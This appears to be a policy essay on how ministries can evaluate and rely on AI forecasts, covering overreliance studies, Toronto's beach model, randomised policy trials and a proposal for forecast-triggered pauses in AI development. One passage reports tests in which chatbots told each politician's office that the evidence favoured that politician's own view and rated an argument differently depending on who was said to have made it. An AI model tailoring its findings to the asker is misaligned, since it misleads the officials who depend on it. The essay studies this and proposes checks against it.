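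These results support the best reply to worries about overreliance, which is that ignoring an accurate forecast also does harm, though that harm is harder to see. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) searched 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents for cases of overreliance. Such a database would be unlikely to include a family that missed out on food stamps because a caseworker distrusted a correct answer. A ministry that counted only scandals would make its officials too cautious.

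The reply is strongest where somebody has shown that the system is accurate. Questions about food stamp rules have right answers, and experts had checked them. Forecasts of events a few months away now also have a good record. Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of a national tax reform's effects, so an official who gives such a forecast little weight may not be making a mistake.

Recent experiments on other groups suggest how bad overreliance can get. In one, described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, researchers deliberately chose a model that was usually wrong on their questions. Accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it, while willingness to admit ignorance was 44% without AI and 3% with it. Paying AI users for accuracy raised their figures to only 16% and 8%. Because the researchers chose such a bad model, the experiment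 doesn't measure how often people follow AI into error.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people searching for information with a chatbot. When its first answer was wrong, people who trusted the chatbot more did worse, as did those who rated themselves as highly familiar with the subject. People who knew more about chatbots did better. An official's claim to know the subject is therefore weak evidence that they would notice a wrong forecast.

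### Whether explanations, confidence or warnings help

Explanations help when they make an error easier to find. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants judged a chatbot's statements about a dataset. Citations made them less inclined to believe wrong statements and tended to make them more inclined to believe right ones. Showing the computer code behind a wrong statement also reduced belief in it, though by less. Although the experiment measured belief rather than decisions, a ministry should want explanations to have this effect, since an explanation that raises trust in every claim doesn't help officials tell right claims from wrong ones.

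Other studies have found that explanations increase overreliance. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. They are therefore less likely to help with policy forecasts, which are hard to check. An official can follow a citation to see whether unemployment really was 5% last month, but can't look up what unemployment would have been without a tax cut. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible than that of older automated systems. It also warns that people's tendency to accept automated advice could amplify the harm when a model makes careless causal claims. Officials are less likely to notice this carelessness than a missing source, because it can consist of leaving out a caveat about correlation.

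A stated probability should help more than words like "likely". If an official thinks there is a 30% chance of recession and a system that is right 80% of the time predicts one, the official's estimate should rise to 63%, or to 39% if the system is right only 60% of the time. The calculation assumes that the system is equally accurate whether or not a recession is coming. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) concludes that people who receive advice in words from an opaque algorithm may not treat it as a signal of known strength, and that the advice may sometimes reinforce what they already believe. It leaves the effect of calibrated probabilities to future experiments. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier research in which confidence scores raised trust without improving accuracy, because people and models made similar mistakes.

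Warnings have a weak record too. Gosciak and colleagues found limited evidence in earlier work that they are effective, and some risk that they put people off accurate suggestions. A banner on every forecast saying "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help an official tell which forecasts are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that overreliance appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, so results may also depend on the setting. A ministry should test a warning or a new display on its own staff, and check that it lowers overreliance enough to justify any rise in underreliance.

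### Choosing the convenient forecast

The experiments mostly involve people with no stake in the answer, but a finance minister has one, because a forecast of strong growth makes tax rises and spending cuts look unnecessary. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared governments' forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, the forecasts overestimated the budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was greater during booms.

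Some of this could be honest error, since many people expect a boom to continue. But Frankel also found that forecasts were even more biased in countries subject to the euro area's budget rules. Those rules limit deficits, so a government that expects to break them can either change its budget or forecast that the deficit will shrink. The finding fits the idea that governments make more optimistic forecasts when a rule gives them a reason to, but it doesn't prove that motive, because euro area countries differ from others in many ways.

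An official can keep rewording a question to an AI until it gives a convenient forecast, but a ministry can check for this by logging every run. If officials choose forecasts without regard to convenience, the ones they use should fall above and below the average of all the runs about equally often. One budget that assumes 1.9% growth when the average run gave 1.5% is weak evidence of a problem, but if 18 out of 20 budgets used above-average growth forecasts, that would be hard to explain unless officials were choosing them for convenience.

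The official may not even need to try twice, because a language model can adjust its answer to whoever is asking. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) describes tests of this by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. A chatbot had to reply to two emails asking what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supports. One came from the office of a German centre-left politician who favoured strong regulation, and the other came from the office of a centre-right politician who worried about its costs. The chatbot told the first office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the second that the evidence favoured caution, with "medium" confidence each time.

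The emails had different senders and stated different worries, and the prompt asked the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. Marsh also says that the tests were small and that the reversal didn't always happen. Still, it happened even though both emails asked for an evidence-based answer. In another test, a chatbot rated the same argument for nuclear power 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university economics institute and 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to a foundation that usually opposes nuclear power. Many people would conclude the opposite, that an argument must be strong if it has convinced an opponent.

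Official guidance can make this worse. Some of the guides that AlgorithmWatch reviewed advise officials to add context such as the name of the minister the briefing is for. That may improve the briefing's tone, but the minister's name should not affect a forecast.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, use a mathematical model to find that politically tilted advice matters most when people's political preferences and their beliefs about the facts point in different directions. For example, tilted advice might persuade a minister who wants a tax cut to stop fearing that it will widen the deficit, but a minister without that fear would cut taxes anyway. They also show that varying stated preferences and beliefs separately can reveal how far the AI responds to the facts. A ministry could ask for the same forecast four times, once for each combination of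 whether the user wants the tax cut and whether the user expects it to pay for itself. The four answers should be the same apart from ordinary variation between runs.

### Toronto's beaches

In the summer of 2022, Toronto's public health department used a machine-learning model to decide when to open two of the city's most polluted beaches. Laboratory tests for bacteria take up to 24 hours, so the city had relied on water samples from the day before. The supplier, Cann Forecast, advertised its forecasts as 90% accurate on average. A model that always predicted "safe" would be just as accurate at a beach where the water is unsafe one day in ten.

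The Information's *Toronto Tapped Artificial Intelligence to Warn Swimmers. The Experiment Failed* (2022) compared the forecasts with the city's own water samples. At Sunnyside Beach the water was unsafe on 50 days. The model identified 19 of them, and the city left the beach open on the other 31. The old method, which used day-old test results, would have missed 23. So on at least eight days the city followed the model and left the beach open when the old method would have closed it. This was overreliance in the strict sense, because better evidence was available.

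The department replied that its staff made the decisions after considering any anomalies in the forecasts. Yet the flags posted at the two beaches never differed from the model's predictions. According to *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, city officials never checked the model's performance over the summer, although daily samples would have allowed them to. A local swimmer who worked for a water-monitoring group noticed the discrepancies within a couple of weeks. In August the department still defended the model to a newspaper as a significant improvement. Five days later, it discovered that the model had been using faulty weather data.

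A later comparison by another Ontario health authority, Windsor-Essex County Health Unit's *2025 Predictive Modeling Program Evaluation Auxiliary Report* (2026), found a moderate correlation of 0.46 between predicted and measured bacteria levels and put 93% of predictions in its top two validity categories. The second category includes some underestimates of the risk, so a swimmer would still want to know what share of unsafe days the model correctly identified. The City of Toronto's *about beach water quality* now describes daily sampling, with warning signs when bacteria levels are unsafe.

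Toronto's beach forecast was about as easy to check as a government forecast can be. The bacteria count arrived within a day, and opening the beach didn't change it. If staff can go a summer without overriding a model even then, a promise that officials will review a two-year inflation forecast gives little assurance without a record of what they changed and why.

### Who answers for the decision

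When reporters asked about the beaches, Cann Forecast referred them to the department, and the department said that people had made the decisions. Responsibility had not formally changed, but nobody could explain the 31 days. Medaglia (2025) warns in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* that unclear chains of responsibility make it hard for people to get redress when an AI-based service fails, especially where contractors are involved.

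Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, sees a similar problem in monetary policy. A committee may keep full authority over interest rates while AI increasingly determines which risks and scenarios its members consider. She argues that accountability has to begin with the analysis, before the committee sets rates. The bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it.

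Committees may always have voted on the basis of models that few members could rebuild. Mustacchi accepts that central banks have long relied on models, but thinks AI changes the speed, scale and variety of the information they handle, and that opaque systems make the reasoning harder to explain. The difference is probably smaller for the European Central Bank's forecasting model, whose inputs staff choose themselves, than for a chatbot that an adviser consults privately. An audit cannot measure reliance on a chatbot if there is no record of it. Germany's digital minister told a newspaper that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

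### One model in many agencies

If five agencies each have a 20% chance of being wrong about a question, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five are wrong is about 0.03%. A minister who hears the same answer from all of them therefore has good reason to believe it. If all five instead pass on the same model's answer, the chance that they are all wrong is 20%, and hearing it from five agencies gives the minister no more reason to believe it than hearing it from one.

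Marsh warns that apparent consensus among officials may only reflect chatbots giving similar answers to similar prompts. Reviewing each answer separately can't reveal this, so somebody has to compare answers across users. Buying chatbots from different suppliers may not prevent the problem. When the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that reproduced the figures and found that several chatbots suggested it when asked how to fix trade deficits. Marsh concedes that nobody can prove the administration got the formula from a chatbot, but the agreement between chatbots matters more to a government that hopes to get independent opinions by asking several of them.

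Human forecasters share errors too, as they did when inflation took off in 2021, so a government should compare the agencies' shared errors with their record before they adopted the model. It can measure the change by giving several agencies the same test briefs, with and without AI. If two agencies are each wrong on 20% of the briefs and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4%. If both are wrong on 15%, the second agency is wrong on three-quarters of the briefs the first gets wrong, so its advice is a weak check on the first's. Some of that overlap occurs because some briefs are harder for everyone, so the government should measure how much the overlap grows when the agencies use AI.

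## Arranging decisions so that a wrong forecast is found out

Staff at Turkey's national employment agency expected its vocational courses to raise trainees' chance of having a job by 24 percentage points. *The Impact of Vocational Training for the Unemployed* (Hirshleifer, McKenzie and colleagues, 2014) found that the courses raised it by about two points, and that the small gains disappeared within three years. The government had already expanded its training programmes from 32,000 people in 2008 to 250,000 in 2011. It learned how little the courses did because it had let researchers allocate places by lottery and follow everyone who applied.

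A ministry that uses AI forecasts can catch its own errors in much the same way. In order, it should:

1. Record the forecast, the exact model version and the assumptions before the decision.
2. Get rival forecasts from a simple baseline, human experts and another developer's model.
3. Run the system for a while without showing its forecasts to the people who decide.
4. Introduce the policy by lottery or in stages.
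5. Name the early indicators, and say what they can justify.
6. Have a separate body score the results.
7. Set in advance the results that would end the system's use.

### Before anyone acts on the forecast

FluSight, the influenza forecasting project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is a good model for keeping records. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* describes how teams submitted weekly forecasts of hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead, in a fixed format. Each forecast gave 23 points on a probability distribution, so a team that covered every listed state and territory submitted nearly 4,900 numbers a week. Software can do this easily. But teams could choose which places and weeks to forecast, and leaving out the hard ones could make a team look more accurate than it was. A ministry that records only the forecasts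 it used will have the same problem.

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected rival forecasts of cases and deaths for 32 countries. According to *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, the hub compared the teams' forecasts with a naive one that repeated the latest weekly figure. A naive forecast takes almost no effort to make, and the comparison shows whether the elaborate ones are any better. The hub also combined the teams' forecasts into one, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control used publicly. It later switched from averaging the forecasts to taking their median, so the record of the combined forecast covers two methods.

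Human experts cost more, and they can be badly wrong in either direction. The World Bank's *The results are in* reports that 136 people forecast the results of a job voucher trial, with a median guess of a short-term gain of 8 percentage points. The actual gain was 39.5, and only 4% gave a figure within the trial's margin of error. The Turkish staff, by contrast, guessed too high. An average of earlier training trials, which had mostly found small effects, would have been much more accurate than their forecasts, but a similar average would probably have failed to predict the vouchers' success.

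Applicants for the Turkish courses predicted their chances of employment without training fairly well. On average, they gave themselves a 31% chance of having a job, and 36% of the control group had one. They were less accurate about the effect of training, which they expected to add 32 percentage points. This is another reason to ask every rival for forecasts both with and without the policy, and to score the difference separately.

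Hospitals often test an AI system in a silent trial, running it on current patients without letting it affect their care. According to *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), this shows how the system performs locally, whether it fits existing routines and where to set its risk thresholds. Toronto could have spent a summer comparing its beach forecasts with the old method's before flying flags based on them, though this would have meant running two systems while using only one. A silent trial proves little unless someone has fixed the measure of success. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found huge variation in how hospitals run these trials and what they measure.

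A silent trial, which hides the forecasts from officials, also can't show how officials would use them. Several Swiss employment offices gave a random half of their caseworkers statistical predictions of how well each programme would work for a client. According to Lechner, the caseworkers largely ignored them. After a silent trial, a ministry therefore needs a second trial in which only some officials see the forecasts.

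### Giving the policy something to be compared with

The Turkish researchers chose 130 courses that had more suitable applicants than places. A computer then randomly assigned 3,001 of the 5,902 applicants to the training group and the rest to a control group. The control group missed a course, but with too few places, some applicants would have been turned away anyway. They didn't lose much, as publicly run courses raised earnings by $15 a month for at most a year and a half, or at most $270 in all. The Economic Research Forum's *Vocational training fails the cost-benefit test* (2017) puts the cost of training at $1,600 to $1,800 a person.

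After a lottery, people in the control group may still be offered training, because providers earn money for each trainee and fill empty places quickly. This happened to a third of the control group in an earlier trial in the Dominican Republic. The Turkish researchers prevented it by drawing a separate waiting list from which providers could fill empty places.

A lottery among individuals also misses any harm to people outside the programme. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested help with job searches in 235 French labour markets. They drew lots to set the share of eligible young people in each place who would be assigned to the programme (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all), then drew lots to choose the people. After eight months, those assigned to it were more likely to have stable jobs. But the gains didn't last, and they seem to have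 come partly at the expense of job seekers who got no help. A ministry that expects such competition for jobs should draw lots among districts.

Letting places volunteer is easier but much less reliable. The Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation, a US government body, runs pilots of new ways to pay for health care. GAO's *CMS Innovation Center* (2026), a report by the US government's auditor, explains that organisations tend to join pilots they expect to profit from and leave when they face losses. In 18 completed pilots, the share of health care organisations that dropped out ranged from zero to 78%.

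### What early results can show

Riverside County in California ran a randomised trial of job training in the late 1980s, and researchers followed the participants for nine years. Training raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period, but by 11.7 points over the first six quarters. Anyone who had judged the programme on those six quarters alone would have thought its average effect was nearly twice as large as it was.

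Athey, Chetty and colleagues (*The Surrogate Index*, 2025) got much closer using only early results. They used records from three other Californian sites to estimate how people's employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters predicted their employment over nine years. They applied the resulting formula to everyone in the Riverside trial, then compared the predictions for the training group with those for the control group. The estimated effect was 6.1 points.

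The method assumes that training affects later employment only through the early indicators, and that the indicators predict the same future at every site. Both assumptions are doubtful. Riverside urged people to take any job, while the other sites put more effort into building skills, so two people with the same job after a year could have quite different prospects. Athey and colleagues tested for differences between the sites and found them. Without the first assumption, the data would be consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Six quarters also looks like the right choice partly because the final answer is known, and using three quarters would have given an estimate of 4.2.

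*Estimating long-term treatment effects* tested the method on nine long trials in development economics and found that it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. That is a large error when the whole effect may be only 0.1. Early indicators are safest for detecting that a policy isn't really happening, for example because hardly anyone attends the courses, and are weaker evidence that it has succeeded.

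### Keeping score and knowing when to stop

The Innovation Center is also the best precedent for separate scoring and a rule for stopping. By law, it must change or end a pilot unless the pilot improves care without raising spending or cuts spending without harming care. According to CMS's *CMMI Model Certifications*, the law also requires the agency's Chief Actuary to certify a pilot before it is extended. According to GAO, the actuaries approve a pilot if they think it is 90% to 95% likely to save money.

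Of the 70 pilots tested by January 2025, the agency had extended four. One of them required prior approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides and saved $1 billion in five years. This testing is slow and expensive. Preparing a pilot typically takes 18 to 36 months, and the centre committed $11.4 billion from 2011 to 2024. The Congressional Budget Office first forecast that the centre would save money, but in 2023 it concluded that the centre had added $5.4 billion to federal spending over its first ten years, because the pilots cost much more than they saved. That estimate may be too harsh, since it leaves out any benefit from stopping bad ideas that Congress might otherwise have adopted nationwide.

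The scoring has weaknesses too. The Chief Actuary works for the agency that runs the pilots, and certifies only their effect on spending. The agency has never extended a pilot mainly for improving care.

A stopping rule also needs to limit the other reasons for stopping. The agency can end some pilots because money has run out or because it decides that continuing is no longer in the public interest (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In March 2025 the agency announced that it would end four early, saying this would save $750 million. As the National Law Review points out, it didn't explain how it had calculated the figure. Courts can't review these decisions. A ministry could also drop an AI system for giving unwelcome forecasts, so it should publish its reasons together with the system's scores.

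### A job-training scheme, district by district

All the numbers in this example are invented. A ministry is considering a three-month course for unemployed people in 60 districts, each with 1,000 registered job seekers. The course costs £1,500 a person, and to be worth the money it must raise the share in work a year later by four percentage points. In March 2027 the ministry records these forecasts:

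| Forecaster | In work without the course | In work with the course | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| Another developer's AI system | 41% | 46% | +5 points |
| Ministry's experts | 40% | 48% | +8 points |
| Average of past trials | not given | not given | +2 points |

The AI system also gives a range of three to nine points, which should contain the measured effect 80% of the time. It has spent six months forecasting employment in each district, and the officials in charge of training did not see those forecasts. They were more accurate than repeating the previous month's figure. That is a good reason to trust its forecast of 40%, but it is little evidence for the estimated effect of six points.

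In April the ministry holds a public draw to choose the thirty districts that will start the course in September 2027. The other thirty will start two years later if the results justify it. The statistics office will count everyone registered in each district at the start, whether or not they attend, so the total doesn't change if a trainee takes a job that another local job seeker would have got. The ministry also announces that it will stop early if fewer than half of the job seekers attend, but won't extend the scheme before the one-year results.

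After six months, attendance is 65%, and employment is four points higher in the districts with the course. A minister wants to announce a success, but under the rule she must wait. After a year, 42.5% of people are in work in those districts and 41% in the others, a gain of 1.5 points. District results have a standard deviation of four points, so the margin of error is about two points either way. This result rules out the four-point gain the scheme needed and every forecast except the average of past trials.

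Without the draw, the ministry would probably have reached the opposite conclusion. Only 38% of the previous year's job seekers had found work after a year. Comparing that with 42.5%, the ministry would have credited the course with a gain of 4.5 percentage points, although most of the improvement also happened where there was no course.

The ministry cancels the second stage and saves £45 million. If the AI system had been right about the six points, the delay would have left 1,800 more people out of work at the one-year mark. That is the risk of running the experiment, but it is small for a ministry that can't find enough teachers to start everywhere at once, because some areas would have had to wait anyway.

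Even a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges miss one time in five, so one miss doesn't justify abandoning the AI system. The ministry has decided to stop using the system to forecast the effects of training schemes if five or more of its first ten ranges miss. A well-calibrated system would have about a 3% chance of missing that many. In the meantime, the ministry bases its plans on the average result of past trials and keeps using the system to forecast district employment, where it has done well.

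### A forecast that would halt AI development

Some forecasts are about events that no government would allow as an experiment. The economist Jason Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that AI forecasts of catastrophe should trigger a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Earlier proposals, such as the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), would require extra safeguards when a model reaches a "tripwire" capability, such as the ability to spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. Abaluck objects that such capabilities may be a poor measure of danger or appear only after the dangerous change has happened.

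Under Abaluck's proposal, a government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting models with access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer's plans go ahead. A rule fixed in advance would combine the estimates, perhaps by taking the highest. If the result crossed a threshold, development would pause while people carried out an extensive safety audit. Development would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck leaves the threshold to later work, but says a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action.

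He wants the questions to be as precise as a betting contract. In his example, OpenAI gives outside developers general access to a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The question is how likely it is that an AI-assisted biological incident then kills at least a million people by June 2029. The incident counts only if access to GPT-7 was a necessary or substantial cause. The question is admirably specific, but applying the last condition could require someone to judge whether the attackers would have succeeded without GPT-7.

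If the forecast triggers a pause, OpenAI doesn't release the model and the question never resolves. A true alarm then looks the same as a false one, because both are followed by a pause and no disaster. This also affects the rule for resuming. If the forecasting models overestimate the risk, no outcome during the pause will correct them, so the auditors may have to find the mistake.

Allowing one release would teach the regulator very little. Suppose the forecast puts the risk of a disaster within a year at 10%, and the true risk is 2%. The chance of a year without a disaster is 90% if the risk is 10%, and 98% if it is 2%. A regulator who initially thought the two figures equally likely would be only 52% sure of the lower one after a year without a disaster.

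To reject the 10% forecast at the usual 5% significance level, the regulator would need about 61 independent cases with at most two disasters. The chance of so few disasters is 4.9% if the true rate is 10% and 88% if it is 2%, so the test would usually detect the error if the true rate were 2%. At four releases a year, 61 cases would take about 15 years. Several developers could supply them faster, but the cases wouldn't be independent because the models are similar and are released into the same world. The regulator would also have to allow all 61 releases despite the forecasts, and if the forecasts were right, about six would end in disaster.

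Abaluck proposes validating the forecasting models on related events that happen often, such as release dates, the test scores of unreleased models, security incidents short of a disaster, and AI's success at persuading people to do things. For example, Anthropic asked its model Claude Mythos Preview to speed up the training of a small neural network. The model made it about 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled person. A forecasting model could predict the next model's result on a similar task and be scored soon afterwards. Abaluck would also require comparisons with superforecasters and prediction markets. When he wrote in June 2026, he thought the best human forecasters were ahead. AI systems have since matched them on public short-term questions, but not yet on questions about what is happening inside a developer.

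It isn't clear that skill at these questions carries over to forecasting catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. Choosing the most accurate short-term forecasters therefore wouldn't have settled which estimate of the risk to believe. The result doesn't rule out that skill carries over, because nobody can score the long-term forecasts yet.

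Outperforming human forecasters on questions about AI is also a weak test. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI did achieve one by then. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Abaluck's forecasting models should have to beat that rule as well as the human forecasters.

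The choice of validation events matters too. A model that can read a developer's schedule should predict release dates well, but that doesn't show it can predict what terrorists will do. Events closer to the disaster are more useful, though small errors can multiply. Suppose a disaster takes four steps, each with a 50% chance once the one before it has happened. The overall risk is about 6%. A model that puts each step at 70% would forecast 24%, about four times too high, despite being off by only 20 percentage points on each step.

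*Dark Speculation* (2025) asks what happens if a regulator greatly overestimates the chance of a catastrophe. Taking the highest of several forecasts makes such an overestimate more likely. If ten forecasts each have a 1% chance per quarter of wrongly crossing the threshold, and their errors are unrelated, there is a 33% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

Abaluck acknowledges that a regulator would ideally know how much each response would reduce the risk, but argues that a conditional forecast can still show that some action is needed, even if it can't show which. That is true only if some available action would help. If the risk were 10% with development and 9% with a pause, a regulator who saw only the 10% would greatly overestimate the benefit of a pause. The forecast is therefore a better trigger for the audit than for an automatic pause, unless the possible loss is so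 great that even a 2% risk would justify stopping.

### Fairness, secrecy and short-lived models

Drawing lots for public help can be unfair, especially when a government has good evidence that the help works and enough money for everyone. The objection is much weaker when places are scarce or the benefit is in doubt. The Turkish researchers never told applicants about the evaluation, which a government might find hard to defend, but a ministry can announce its draw. Some countries' laws may forbid treating similar people differently. A legislature can make an exception, as the US Congress did for the Innovation Center. That law, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation*, allows the government to limit a pilot to certain areas. If people have a legal right to a benefit, a ministry can still randomise extra help with applying for it.

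Secrecy is harder to get around. Abaluck's forecasting models would release only their probabilities to the public, and sealed explanations to the regulator, to protect developers' secrets. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a 10% forecast rested on good evidence. The regulator could at least publish a digital fingerprint of each forecast file on the day the forecast is made, and the file itself once that is safe. Any later change to the file would change its fingerprint. Numbering the files would stop the regulator from sealing several contradictory forecasts and revealing only the best one. The regulator could also publish forecasts of the validation events in full after those events resolve.

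If the supplier replaces the AI model during a two-year trial, the ministry can give each new version the original brief for every trial still under way. When a result comes in, it will have a dated forecast from each version, including the latest. The ministry must keep interim results from reaching the new versions. If it hasn't kept the briefs, it has to start again with a silent trial.

### Decisions that happen only once

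A country can't hold a lottery to decide whether to adopt a new currency, and it won't get 61 attempts. Officials can still ask whether the choice depends on the forecast. Suppose a regulator can't tell whether releasing an AI model carries a 10% or a 2% risk of a disaster costing £1,000 billion. The figures below, also invented, add the cost of each option to the expected cost of the remaining risk:

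| Option | Cost of the option | Share of risk removed | Total if the risk is 10% | Total if the risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | £0 | none | £100bn | £20bn |
| Release in three months with safeguards | £15bn | 60% | £55bn | £23bn |
| Cancel the release | £40bn | all | £40bn | £40bn |

The delayed release is never the cheapest option, but it costs at most £15 billion more than the cheapest. Releasing now could cost £60 billion more, and cancelling could cost £20 billion more. If the regulator can't find out which forecast is right, the delayed release is a sensible compromise. But if the disaster would cost £5,000 billion, cancelling is cheapest under both forecasts, so the regulator doesn't need to know which is right. The weak point is the 60%, which is a causal forecast. The regulator can test parts of it before the release, such as whether the safeguards block dangerous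 requests.

Taking steps that can be undone also helps. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't take back the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, once it has published them. The Carnegie Endowment warns that people who have the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that the possibility of transformative AI justifies radical efforts to keep options open. But waiting can also close off options. For example, a central bank that waits to see whether a bank run is serious may no longer be able to stop it.

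*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises governments to use forecasts to plan for several scenarios instead of choosing the best policy for a single estimate. It suggests tying changes of plan to observable events, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks without help. Officials can check whether such an event has happened, but they can't check whether an estimated risk of 10% was correct. A finance ministry unsure about a recession could likewise prepare a stimulus now and release the money only if unemployment rises by half a percentage point within three months.
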